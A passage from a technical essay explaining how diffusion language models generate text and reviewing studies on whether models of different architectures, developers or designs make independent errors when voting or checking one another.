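L = E[(1/t) Σ −log p(xᵢ | z)], summed over all masked positions i

where z is the text with its blanks, xᵢ is the correct token at position i, and E is the average over texts, values of t and choices of blanks. In a text of 100 tokens, t = 0.1 hides about 10 tokens and t = 0.9 hides about 90. Dividing by t gives both cases the same total weight, as if the network had predicted 100 tokens each time.

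The model starts its answer as a row of masks after the prompt. At each step it predicts all the masked tokens, keeps the most probable predictions and masks the rest again. Filling 256 masks takes 256 steps at one token per step, or 32 steps at eight tokens per step.

*Bifocal Diffusion Language Models* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model that makes this saving can't keep an ordinary key-value cache. Tokens attend to later positions as well as earlier ones, so filling any blank changes the keys and values of all the other tokens, and the model has to recompute everything at each step. Block diffusion is a compromise. The model divides its answer into blocks, typically of 32 to 128 tokens, and completes them from left to right. Tokens within a block attend to each other in both directions, but finished blocks no longer change, so the model can cache them. With blocks of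 one token, this is the same as autoregressive generation.

Many diffusion language models can't correct their own mistakes, though developers often credit them with this ability. *Finish First, Perfect Later* (Tian, Cui and colleagues, 2025) points out that two widely used open models, LLaDA and Dream, never change a token once they have accepted it. Tian and colleagues made both models finish a draft and then repeatedly hide and refill random parts of it. With the same total number of steps, the average score on five tests rose from 29.0 to 34.6 for Dream and from 21.3 to 24.5 for LLaDA.

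Google's DiffusionGemma is designed to revise its text. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), its training replaces tokens with random ones instead of masks, so the network has to learn which tokens are wrong. It can replace any token in the current 256-token block until the block is finished.

Diffusion changes the training objective and the order of generation, but the network is usually still a transformer. DiffusionGemma has the same layers as Gemma 4, except that tokens within a block can attend to later ones and a small extra component (7.8 million of the model's 25.2 billion parameters) passes each step's predictions on to the next. Chen and colleagues depart further from the standard design by adding Mamba layers that read the text backwards, though they keep left-to-right attention, which allows caching.

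### Choosing several words at once

When a diffusion model fills two blanks in the same step, it chooses each word without seeing the other. Suppose "New York" and "Los Angeles" are equally likely to complete "She moved to ___ ___". For the first blank, "New" and "Los" each have a probability of ½. For the second, "York" and "Angeles" do too. If the model draws both words independently, the four combinations are equally likely:

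| | York | Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| **New** | ¼ | ¼ |
| **Los** | ¼ | ¼ |

A diffusion language model can fill two blanks at once, choosing each word independently. If "New York" and "Los Angeles" are equally likely, it will write "New Angeles" or "Los York" half the time. The probabilities for each blank are already correct, so better training would not solve the problem.

Filling a name's two blanks in separate steps prevents mismatched words. If the model fills only the first blank, for example with "New", it can use that word in the next step, and the probability of "York" rises to 1. The model can still fill unrelated blanks in the same step. If a block contains five such names, filling all ten blanks at once gets every name right only one time in 32. Filling the five first words in one step and the five second words in the next gets all five names right.

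DiffusionGemma decides how many tokens to accept at each step by measuring its uncertainty about each position with entropy:

H = −Σ p log p, summed over all possible tokens

Entropy is 0 when one token is certain and about 0.69 when two are equally likely. The model ranks the positions from lowest to highest entropy and accepts each one only if the entropies of the positions accepted before it total at most 0.1. If the rest of the block is certain, the model accepts one of the two words in the city's name, which brings the total to about 0.69. It then can't accept the other word in the same step, so it puts a random token in that position. At the next step, the accepted word makes the other one almost certain.

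With too few steps, diffusion models make many errors that have nothing to do with what they have learned. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Potential of Diffusion Large Language Models in Code Generation*, gave several models room for 512 tokens and varied the number of steps. These are the shares of HumanEval programming problems that two of them solved:

| Steps | Average tokens per step | LLaDA-8B | DiffuCoder-7B |
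|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1 | 45.7% | 61.6% |
| 128 | 4 | 22.6% | 51.8% |
| 32 | 16 | 3.7% | 38.4% |
| 8 | 64 | 0.6% | 28.7% |

The amount of empty space a diffusion model is given to fill also affects its accuracy. Dream-Coder solved 64.0% of the problems with room for 128 tokens, but only 52.4% with room for 2,048. A buyer could therefore change a diffusion model's errors by adjusting this setting, which autoregressive models don't have.

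Training can reduce the number of steps a model needs. After the first stage of its training, DiffusionGemma often got stuck repeating words when limited to 48 steps per block. Google then used reinforcement learning to reward good answers while also teaching the model to reach them in fewer steps. It now needs about 12 steps per block on average, and uses more for difficult programming problems than for easy ones.

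### From LLaDA to Mercury 3

LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model trained from scratch with masked diffusion, appeared in February 2025. That same month, Inception introduced Mercury Coder, the first commercial diffusion language model of substantial size. Google followed in May with Gemini Diffusion, which performed about as well as Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, one of its small models at the time, according to The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model*.

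Mercury 2 added reasoning before the answer. It responded in 1.7 seconds, compared with 14.4 for Gemini 3 Flash, but scored lower on the graduate science test GPQA-Diamond (74 against 90) and the programming test LiveCodeBench (67 against 91). It scored higher on the mathematics contest AIME (91 against 78). LLaDA has grown to 100 billion parameters, and Google released DiffusionGemma on 10 June 2026.

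Inception released Mercury 2.5 on 8 September and compared it with Claude Haiku 4.5 and other low-cost models in *Introducing Mercury 2.5*. Mercury 3 followed on 19 October. According to Inception's *Diffusion at Scale*, it is more than 40 times as large as the first Mercury, produces 1,068 tokens per second and outperforms GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 on a range of benchmarks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Inception's Mercury 3* that it is four to eight times as fast as such competitors.

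Luna and Haiku are OpenAI's and Anthropic's small, fast models, so the best diffusion model still trails those companies' flagships by at least one tier. *Why Inception's Mercury 3 upends AI economics* (Hiner, 2026) likewise places Mercury 3 level with their low- and mid-tier models. The gap may depend on the task. In one Inception customer's test of 50 web-navigation tasks, Mercury 3 completed half, significantly more than GPT-6.1-Sol. Still, a buyer who wants a diffusion model to check a flagship's answers to the hardest questions would have to use a model weaker than the flagship.

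### DiffusionGemma and its parent

DiffusionGemma offers the best comparison of the two ways of generating text, because Google made it from the finished weights of Gemma 4 26B-A4B. The conversion used less than 10% as many tokens as the parent's own training. The result can also still write from left to right, so Google tested the same weights in both modes:

| Test, with reasoning switched on | Gemma 4 | DiffusionGemma, left to right | DiffusionGemma, diffusion |
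|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 82.6 | 78.8 | 77.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 82.3 | 79.8 | 73.2 |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 88.3 | 84.2 | 69.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 77.1 | 71.4 | 69.1 |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard (reasoning) | 64.8 | 59.1 | 47.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.7 | 96.6 | 96.3 |
| Tokens per second | 303 | 204 | 1,479 |

The speeds are for one request at a time on one H100 chip. Gemma 4 reaches 303 tokens per second with an extra module that drafts tokens ahead, and 204 without it. DiffusionGemma produces about 20 tokens per pass through the network, and each pass takes only about three times as long as one of Gemma 4's. A single-token pass spends most of its time moving weights from memory, so processing 256 positions together takes much less time than 256 separate passes.

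The advantage disappears when a server handles about 32 requests at once, because an autoregressive model can then serve many users with each pass. The launch announcement, *DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026), recommends the ordinary Gemma 4 when quality matters most.

The middle column of scores separates two causes of the decline. DiffusionGemma's left-to-right mode has different weights from Gemma 4 but generates in the same order, while its diffusion mode keeps the new weights and changes the order. On MMLU-Pro, the new weights lowered the score by 3.8 points and the new order by another 1.2. On AIME, the new weights lowered it by 4.1 points and the new order by another 15.1. Generating in parallel therefore seems to do the most harm in long chains of reasoning, where one inconsistency between words can make everything after it wrong. Part of the loss may come from shorter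 reasoning, because DiffusionGemma wrote about 4,000 tokens per answer in diffusion mode and 5,200 from left to right, while Gemma 4 wrote 7,200.

To help a buyer check Gemma 4, DiffusionGemma has to succeed where Gemma 4 fails, and total scores reveal little about how often it does. On AIME, DiffusionGemma must have failed in at least 19% of cases where Gemma 4 succeeded, which would produce false alarms. NVIDIA's *DiffusionGemma 26B A4B IT* (2026) lists one benchmark on which DiffusionGemma scores higher, Humanity's Last Exam without tools, by 11.0% to 8.7%, so DiffusionGemma was right and Gemma 4 wrong on at least 2.3% of those questions. However, two runs of Gemma 4 would also differ on some questions, and with web search Gemma 4 scores higher, by 17.2% to 11.9%.

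### Evidence of different behaviour

**Reversed relations.** Autoregressive models often learn a fact in only one direction. Berglund and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. Masked diffusion models are trained in both directions, since training sometimes hides the first name and sometimes the second. Nie and colleagues, who developed the masked diffusion model LLaDA, gave models a line from a famous Chinese poem and asked for the next or the previous line. GPT-4o was much better at next lines than at previous ones, while LLaDA did almost equally well at both and beat GPT-4o at previous lines.

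This is a promising case for a mixed pair, because autoregressive models from different companies should share the weakness. But LLaDA and GPT-4o also differ in size and training data. An autoregressive model converted to diffusion may not gain much, since it learned most of its facts from left to right and its diffusion training may never repeat them.

Autoregressive models fill in a Sudoku from the top left, which is a handicap because the easiest cell to fill may be anywhere in the grid. In 2024, Ye and colleagues trained small models from scratch, and their diffusion model solved every test puzzle, while an autoregressive one solved 21%. Fine-tuning on Sudoku raised DiffusionGemma's solve rate from 0% to 84%, but Google's report gives no result for a Gemma 4 model fine-tuned the same way.

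The order in which a model fills in the cells seems to matter more than whether it uses diffusion. Shah and colleagues trained an autoregressive model on solutions that listed the cells in the order a solver would fill them, and it solved about 94% of its puzzles. Jaeyeon Kim and colleagues raised a masked diffusion model's accuracy from under 7% to about 90% by letting it choose which cells to fill first, without changing its weights. An autoregressive model that reasons in writing can also choose its own order, by working out the easy cells before it writes the grid.

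There is little evidence that diffusion training improves planning in general. Fu and colleagues trained models with and without the diffusion loss and tested both in left-to-right mode. Adding the diffusion loss raised the average score from 72.5 to 72.6 for base models and from 63.2 to 63.6 after instruction training. Adding the autoregressive loss had a much larger effect in diffusion mode, raising scores from 62.8 to 70.3, probably because language has a natural order that random masking doesn't follow.

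Li and colleagues tested long inputs by asking models to find a function in a large body of code. With 8,000 tokens of input, three diffusion models found between 8% and 29% of the functions, while the autoregressive Llama 2 found 1%. But Llama 2 was designed for at most 4,096 tokens, and its score collapsed at about that length, so the collapse probably reflects that limit and not the order in which it generates tokens.

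**Error correction.** Tian and colleagues report that revision improves diffusion models, but many of the mistakes it repairs come from choosing words in parallel, and autoregressive models don't make those mistakes. Revision also does little to correct false beliefs. If the model has learned the wrong year for an event, hiding the year and filling it in again will probably produce the same one.

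### The coding study and its missing baseline

Li and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about which problems diffusion and autoregressive models solve. They compared three diffusion models (Dream-Coder, DiffuCoder and Mercury Coder Small) with three autoregressive ones (Qwen3-8B, Seed-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder) on the pooled problems from three programming benchmarks. They counted a group as solving a problem if any of its three models did.

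The two groups solved 367 problems in common. The autoregressive group alone solved another 149, and the diffusion group alone solved another 105. Adding the diffusion models raised the total solved from 516 to 621. Seed-Coder's program was too slow on one problem that Mercury solved, and Mercury's had a syntax error on one that Seed-Coder solved.

The 105 extra problems look like a benefit of diffusion, but a second group of autoregressive models would also solve some problems that the first group missed. The right baseline is a second autoregressive group that solves 472 problems in total, as the diffusion group did. A weaker group would contribute fewer new problems simply because it solves fewer. The table shows two hypothetical results for such a baseline:

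| Second group | Only the first group | Both groups | Only the second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion models (observed) | 149 | 367 | 105 |
| Autoregressive, hypothetical case A | 149 | 367 | 105 |
| Autoregressive, hypothetical case B | 96 | 420 | 52 |

Diffusion adds nothing that another autoregressive group wouldn't in case A, but accounts for 53 of the 105 problems in case B. The study can't distinguish these cases without the baseline, and Li and colleagues say the result doesn't establish an advantage for either method.

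The groups also differ in ancestry. Dream-Coder and DiffuCoder are both derived from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder, but none of the autoregressive models in the comparison are. Mercury's training data are secret. It solved 93.7% of the problems on the MBPP benchmark, compared with 85.9% for the best autoregressive model. Mercury's strength or differences in training data may therefore account for some of the 105 problems. A fairer test would compare Dream-Coder and DiffuCoder with autoregressive versions of Qwen2.5-Coder that had received similar further training.

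### Models built from autoregressive weights

Many diffusion models start from autoregressive ones because training from scratch is expensive. Dream started from Qwen2.5-7B, and DiffusionGemma from Gemma 4. As with conversions between types of attention, the new model keeps most of what the original model learned, including factual errors.

NVIDIA's Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion shows how close left-to-right generation and diffusion can be. Its models, with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, can each generate text either way with the same weights. Fu and colleagues trained them on the left-to-right loss plus 0.3 times the diffusion loss. In a test of this recipe, average accuracy on programming and mathematics was 70.6% with left-to-right generation and 69.8% with diffusion.

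In a third mode, diffusion drafts several tokens and the same model checks them from left to right, accepting those that match its own choices. This saves time only if the two modes usually choose the same tokens, whereas a buyer who wants independent errors would want them to choose different tokens more often.

Work from October 2026 finds similar closeness in post-training. Qin, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights*, treat post-training as a change that one can add to a model's weights. If A is an autoregressive base model, D is the diffusion model made from it, and A′ and D′ are their post-trained versions, then the changes are

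τ_A = A′ − A and τ_D = D′ − D

They trained both base models on the same 100,000 mathematics examples, and another pair on the same 100,000 programming examples. In each pair, the two models' weight changes were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.009 for mathematics and 0.016 for programming. Yet adding the autoregressive change τ_A to the diffusion model D recovered most of the improvement from diffusion post-training, and sometimes exceeded it. The two changes also moved the model's internal vectors in much more similar directions than random changes did. Very different weight changes can thus have related effects, so distance between weights is a poor measure of how differently two models behave.

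The two versions didn't solve exactly the same problems, however. Among mathematics problems that the diffusion base model failed, each version solved some that the other missed. Qin and colleagues could keep many of both models' successes by mixing the changes:

D + (1 − λ)τ_D + λτ_A, with λ between 0 and 1

Such mixtures, made with changes taken from publicly released models, outperformed the post-trained diffusion models in all nine comparisons for instruction following, mathematics and programming. But both versions generate text by diffusion, so their different successes come from post-training, not the order of generation. The study also lacks a baseline of two post-training runs that differ only in seed.

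A converted model is therefore unlikely to fail independently of its parent. It can give different answers, especially in long reasoning, but many of the differences are new errors, and it is unlikely to correct a false fact that both models learned from the same text. DiffusionGemma could still be useful alongside a model from another company, but most of the benefit would probably come from Gemma's different training data. The ordinary Gemma 4 would offer that benefit too, with higher accuracy.

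Anyone could measure what the order of generation adds by running DiffusionGemma twice in each mode on the same questions. With L for a left-to-right run and D for a diffusion run, the earlier formula for mixing architectures gives the reduction in joint failures:

½(J_LL + J_DD) − J_LD

The weights and training data are identical in every run, so neither could explain the result. The test would miss any benefit of training on masked text from the start, as with LLaDA. Models trained that way have a better chance of making independent errors, but the original LLaDA solved only 47% of HumanEval problems in the study by Li and colleagues, compared with 85% for Qwen3-8B. It would fail on so many problems that pairing it with Qwen would be of limited use, even if their errors were fairly independent. Mercury 3 is much stronger, but Inception's announcement doesn't say whether the company trained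 it from scratch or started from an autoregressive model.

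## Whether groups of different models make fewer errors

A buyer can also ask several models the same question and accept the majority's answer. Suppose three models each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. The vote fails when two or all three of them err, so if they fail independently, its error rate is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.027 + 0.001 = 2.8%

If three models are each wrong on the same 10% of questions, a majority vote is also wrong on 10%, and the two extra models add nothing. The vote can even be wrong more often than any one model. If each of the three pairs shares errors on a separate 5% of the questions, each model is still wrong on 10%, but the vote is wrong on 15% because two wrong models outvote the right one.

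For three or more models, measuring every pair is not enough to predict the vote. Chen gives an example in which three models are each wrong half the time and any two fail together on 25% of questions, exactly as independent models would. Two quite different groups fit that description:

| | No model wrong | One wrong | Two wrong | All wrong | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 25% | 0% | 75% | 0% | 75% |
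| Second group | 0% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% |

Unequal accuracy is a more common problem. If the best of three independent models is wrong on 5% of questions and the other two are each wrong on 20%, their majority vote is wrong on 5.6%, so the buyer would do better to use the best model alone. In *Diversity Matters*, a 2026 study of models that answer questions about images, combining a model with about 52% accuracy and one with about 80% produced a vote that was right 73% of the time.

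### Programs written by twelve models

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of voting among AI-written programs. Twelve models each wrote five programs for every combination of 224 contest-style problems, five programming languages and three prompting strategies, or about 200,000 programs in all. As in Knight and Leveson's experiment, programs first had to pass a few basic tests, and 41% did not. The researchers ran the rest on ten ordinary tests per problem and about 21 tests of edge cases, such as the largest allowed input.

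If two programs fail Fᵢ and Fⱼ of T tests, and their failures fall on the tests at random, the expected number of shared failures is

E = FᵢFⱼ / T

If two programs each fail 5 of 20 tests independently, they should share 1.25 failures on average. If they share 4, the excess is 3.2 standard deviations. Across all pairs of programs, the excess averaged 2.0 standard deviations on ordinary tests and 3.4 on edge cases. Part of that increase comes from the larger number of edge-case tests, because the same correlation produces a larger excess, measured in standard deviations, when there are more tests.

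Nogueira and colleagues then formed groups of three or five programs and counted a group as reliable on a problem if its majority passed every test. Reliability rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.90 for groups of three and 0.91 for groups of five. To find out how much better independent programs would have done, the researchers calculated how often a majority would pass each test if every program kept its failure rate but failed independently of the others. They then compared the two gains:

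effectiveness = (reliability of the vote − members' average) / (reliability if independent − members' average)

The result was 0.43 for groups of three and 0.44 for groups of five. Independent failures would therefore have raised reliability to roughly 0.95. For groups of five, effectiveness depended mostly on whether different models had written the programs:

| What varies within the group | Same for all five programs | At least two different |
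|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompting strategy | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Groups of programs written by a single model had a higher raw reliability score than mixed groups, 0.94 against 0.91. But strong models supplied a disproportionate share of the single-model groups, because more of their programs had passed the basic tests.

The independence baseline treats all tests of a problem as equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee's model of difficulty implies that even programs with nothing in common would fall short of this baseline, because they would all fail more often on the hard tests. This affects both single-model and mixed groups, so the difference between 0.24 and 0.44 is better evidence than either number alone.

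Some pairs of models worked much better together than others. Groups of five drawn from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose failures were the least correlated, reached an effectiveness of 0.69. Even so, no group beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone scored 0.98, while the most reliable pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, scored 0.97.

The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs from 15 problems to find out why they failed. In one problem, programs had to determine whether equal values on a grid were connected. The 34 faulty programs they examined failed the tests in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of using overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring where the values were. This is the reverse of what Knight and Leveson's group found, which was that different mistakes caused failures on the same inputs. A buyer who saw only the test results might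 think such programs were more independent than they are. In another problem, 254 programs ran out of time because they stepped through a long calculation that has a direct solution. Four models wrote 209 of these programs, and the strongest models wrote none.

The twelve models include dense and mixture-of-experts designs. Nogueira and colleagues say that failures were correlated regardless of architecture, but they give no separate figures for each design.

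### Nine judges with two votes

Panels of models that judge text have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent votes that would carry the same information is

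k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%, while a simulated panel of independent judges was right on about 94%.

Kohli tried to control for difficulty by grouping items by how much people disagreed about them, and this explained at most 14% of the shortfall. Difficulty could explain more, because the items people disagree about are not necessarily the ones models tend to get wrong. The models also shared a tendency to answer "contradiction" that has little to do with difficulty. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, and about half of their wrong answers on those items were "contradiction", which was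 correct for only about a sixth of the whole set. Similar training could produce this tendency as easily as similar design.

On two other sets of sentences, the panel did worse than its best member, by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result on a multiple-choice test, where a vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

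### Choosing models by how they write

Can a buyer choose the members of a group better? Tieman and Markou tested this with the compression-based measure mentioned earlier. If C(x) is the size of a response after compression, and xy is two responses joined together, the distance between the responses is

(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

Suppose one response compresses to 400 bytes and another to 500. If they share many phrases and patterns, the joined text might compress to 700 bytes, for a distance of (700 − 400)/500 = 0.6. If they share little, the joined text might compress to 860 bytes, for a distance of 0.92.

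To remove the effects of length and character frequency, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of every response, which destroys the words but changes neither, and measured the distances again. They then used the shuffled distances to predict the original ones and kept only the difference between the predicted and original distances. This correction was essential because, without it, greater distance was weakly associated with more shared errors, not fewer.

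The correlation of −0.15 given earlier between this measure and shared wrong answers covers all 703 pairs of the 38 models and controls only for accuracy. When Tieman and Markou also controlled for differences in meaning, the average partial correlation was −0.216, and it was negative on all ten benchmarks. Pairs that wrote more differently tended to share fewer errors, but the measure accounts for only about 5% of the remaining variation in how the pairs rank on shared errors.

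The estimate also depends on how one measures meaning. It shrank to −0.128 and −0.106 when two stronger text-embedding models replaced the original one, so the first result probably reflects some differences in meaning that the weaker embedding missed. A second version of the measure, which removes each model's typical distance from all the others, varied less, with estimates between −0.25 and −0.28 under all three embeddings.

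For the vote, Tieman and Markou scored all 501,942 possible groups of five and selected the 200 whose members wrote most differently. They compared these with random groups of similar accuracy:

| Per 100 questions | Selected groups | Matched groups |
|---|---|---|
| Majority correct | 72.4 | 71.6 |
| Majority wrong | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| No majority | 16.2 | 15.7 |

The selected groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers. The 95% interval for the reduction is 0.35 to 2.17 wrong answers per 100 questions, so the true benefit could be small. About two thirds of the avoided errors became correct answers, and on the rest the group reached no majority.

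Like Nogueira and colleagues' study, this one does not isolate architecture. Anything that changes how a model writes can affect the measure, including its weights, post-training and sampling settings. In both studies, choosing different models helped somewhat, and the models' measured behaviour was useful for deciding which ones to combine.

### The 67-model study and its correction

Chen's ceiling on what a group of models can achieve comes from a June 2026 paper on 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%) from the mathematics test MATH-500. Chen calculated that the correlations between pairs of models implied a rate of only about 2%, and concluded that such correlations understate the risk of all models failing on the same problem.

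Chen withdrew the 5.2% figure in September. According to *CO · FAILURE* (2026), the study's website, an audit traced all 17 cases to evaluation errors. Sixteen were grading defects, such as a reference answer of "864 inches²" that no response could match, and the other was an answer that had been cut off. The corrected count is 0 of 330. The best single model's score rose from 83.6% to 98.8%, so a perfect method of choosing among the 67 answers could add only 1.2 percentage points.

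A second June finding also did not hold up. Chen had removed the answer options from 79 graduate-level science questions and reported that every model then failed ten of them. Most of those ten made no sense without their options, and at least one model correctly answered each of 54 questions that did. After the audit, the only question that every model in the pool still got wrong was one of 124 from MMLU-Pro, and independent raters found it ambiguous.

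Results from a pool of 67 models reveal little about a buyer's two or three, which can often fail together even if some other model would have been right. Chen also tested all 455 groups of three from a smaller set of 15 models. On MMLU-Pro, the majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member. Among models of similar accuracy, voting did better, and three different models beat three answers from the best one by 2.7 points on average. These voting results date from June, so grading errors may have affected them too, but they agree with older work on image classifiers. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* compared classifiers with accuracies between 74% and 78% and found that combining them helped more when their errors differed more.

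The 67 models include several hybrids, among them Jamba Large 1.7, Qwen3-Next and three Nemotron 3 models. Chen did not compare the hybrids with the transformers, but has published every model's result on every question. Anyone could use these results to check, without new model runs, whether a hybrid and a transformer fail together less often than two equally accurate transformers do. The models would still differ in developer and training data.

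### Groups that mix designs on purpose

No published ensemble appears to combine votes from a transformer, a hybrid and a diffusion model. A few systems mix designs in other ways.

Alshehri, Bencomo and Atapour-Abarghouei (2026), in *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles*, combined nine model configurations from the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen families, including mixture-of-experts models. A system built on them won a contest on Japanese civil law, answering 79 of 82 questions correctly (96.3%) when the organisers supplied the relevant articles of law. When the nine models had to use articles found by a search program, some of them irrelevant, their vote scored 86.6%, while one large Qwen model alone scored 91.5%. The researchers explain that the irrelevant articles misled the weaker models, which then outvoted the stronger ones. They did not test nine models of a single architecture, and their nine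 also differed in developer and prompt, so the win can't be credited to the mix of architectures.

*Unified Multi-Task Relevance Modeling for E-Commerce* (2026) combines models that differ more in design. Its three-model vote includes left-to-right language models and an encoder, which reads the whole text in both directions. Llama 3 8B and the encoder disagreed on 14.2% of the test examples, which the paper attributes to architecture. But the two also differed in pretraining and size, and a disagreement shows only that at least one of them was wrong. *Hidden Clones* (2026) similarly names "architectural family" as the main source of correlated errors among models that read images, but models from one family usually also share a developer and much of their training.

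Two projects combine diffusion and autoregressive models as successive stages of one system. *Planner and Executor* (2025) tests all four combinations of the two types, with one model drafting a plan and another carrying it out. In *Beyond the Sequentiality Bottleneck* (2026), a diffusion model drafts several plans at once, and a larger autoregressive model picks one and writes the answer. This may produce better answers, but nothing checks the autoregressive model's final text for errors.

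### Testing for joint failure

Before relying on a second model as a safeguard, a buyer should measure how often it fails together with the first on the intended task, and compare that rate with the rates for other equally accurate candidates. Labels such as "hybrid" or "different vendor" are a poor substitute for this measurement. Among the pairs that Gorbett and colleagues tested, the share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29%, while choosing models from different families changed the average by about one percentage point.

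Suppose a buyer's current model gets 100 of 1,000 typical questions wrong. A second run of the same model repeats 85 of those errors, another transformer with the same accuracy repeats 60, and an equally accurate hybrid repeats 45. The hybrid therefore repeats 40 fewer errors than the second run does, but the other transformer repeats 25 fewer. Only the remaining 15 could be due to the hybrid's design, and its training data might explain those too. With 100 questions instead of 1,000, the other transformer would repeat about six errors and the hybrid four or five, which is too few to tell them apart.

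The models have to be equally accurate because an inaccurate one can look independent. A model that guessed at random among four options would disagree with 75% of another model's wrong answers and 75% of its right ones, so its disagreement would not indicate which answers were wrong.

Repeated attempts by one model are a useful baseline because they can bring much of the same benefit as adding other models. On *FindStatBench* (2026), a set of 2,329 programming tasks, 60.5% of tasks were solved by at least one of eleven models, about 11 percentage points more than the best model solved alone. Five attempts by one mid-tier model solved about 10 points more than a single attempt. Both gains assume a way to recognise a correct program, and a majority vote among the five attempts gained almost nothing.

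The buyer should carefully read the questions that both models miss, since Chen's 17 joint failures all came from the evaluation itself. The buyer should also score the system as it will run, comparing the whole group with its best member for a vote, or counting the errors that pass without a flag for a checker.

Without an answer key, a buyer can still find some shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. In the paper's illustration, two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The test finds those 6 errors without labels but misses the other 4, in which at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. The result is therefore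 a minimum, and a result of zero doesn't rule out shared errors.
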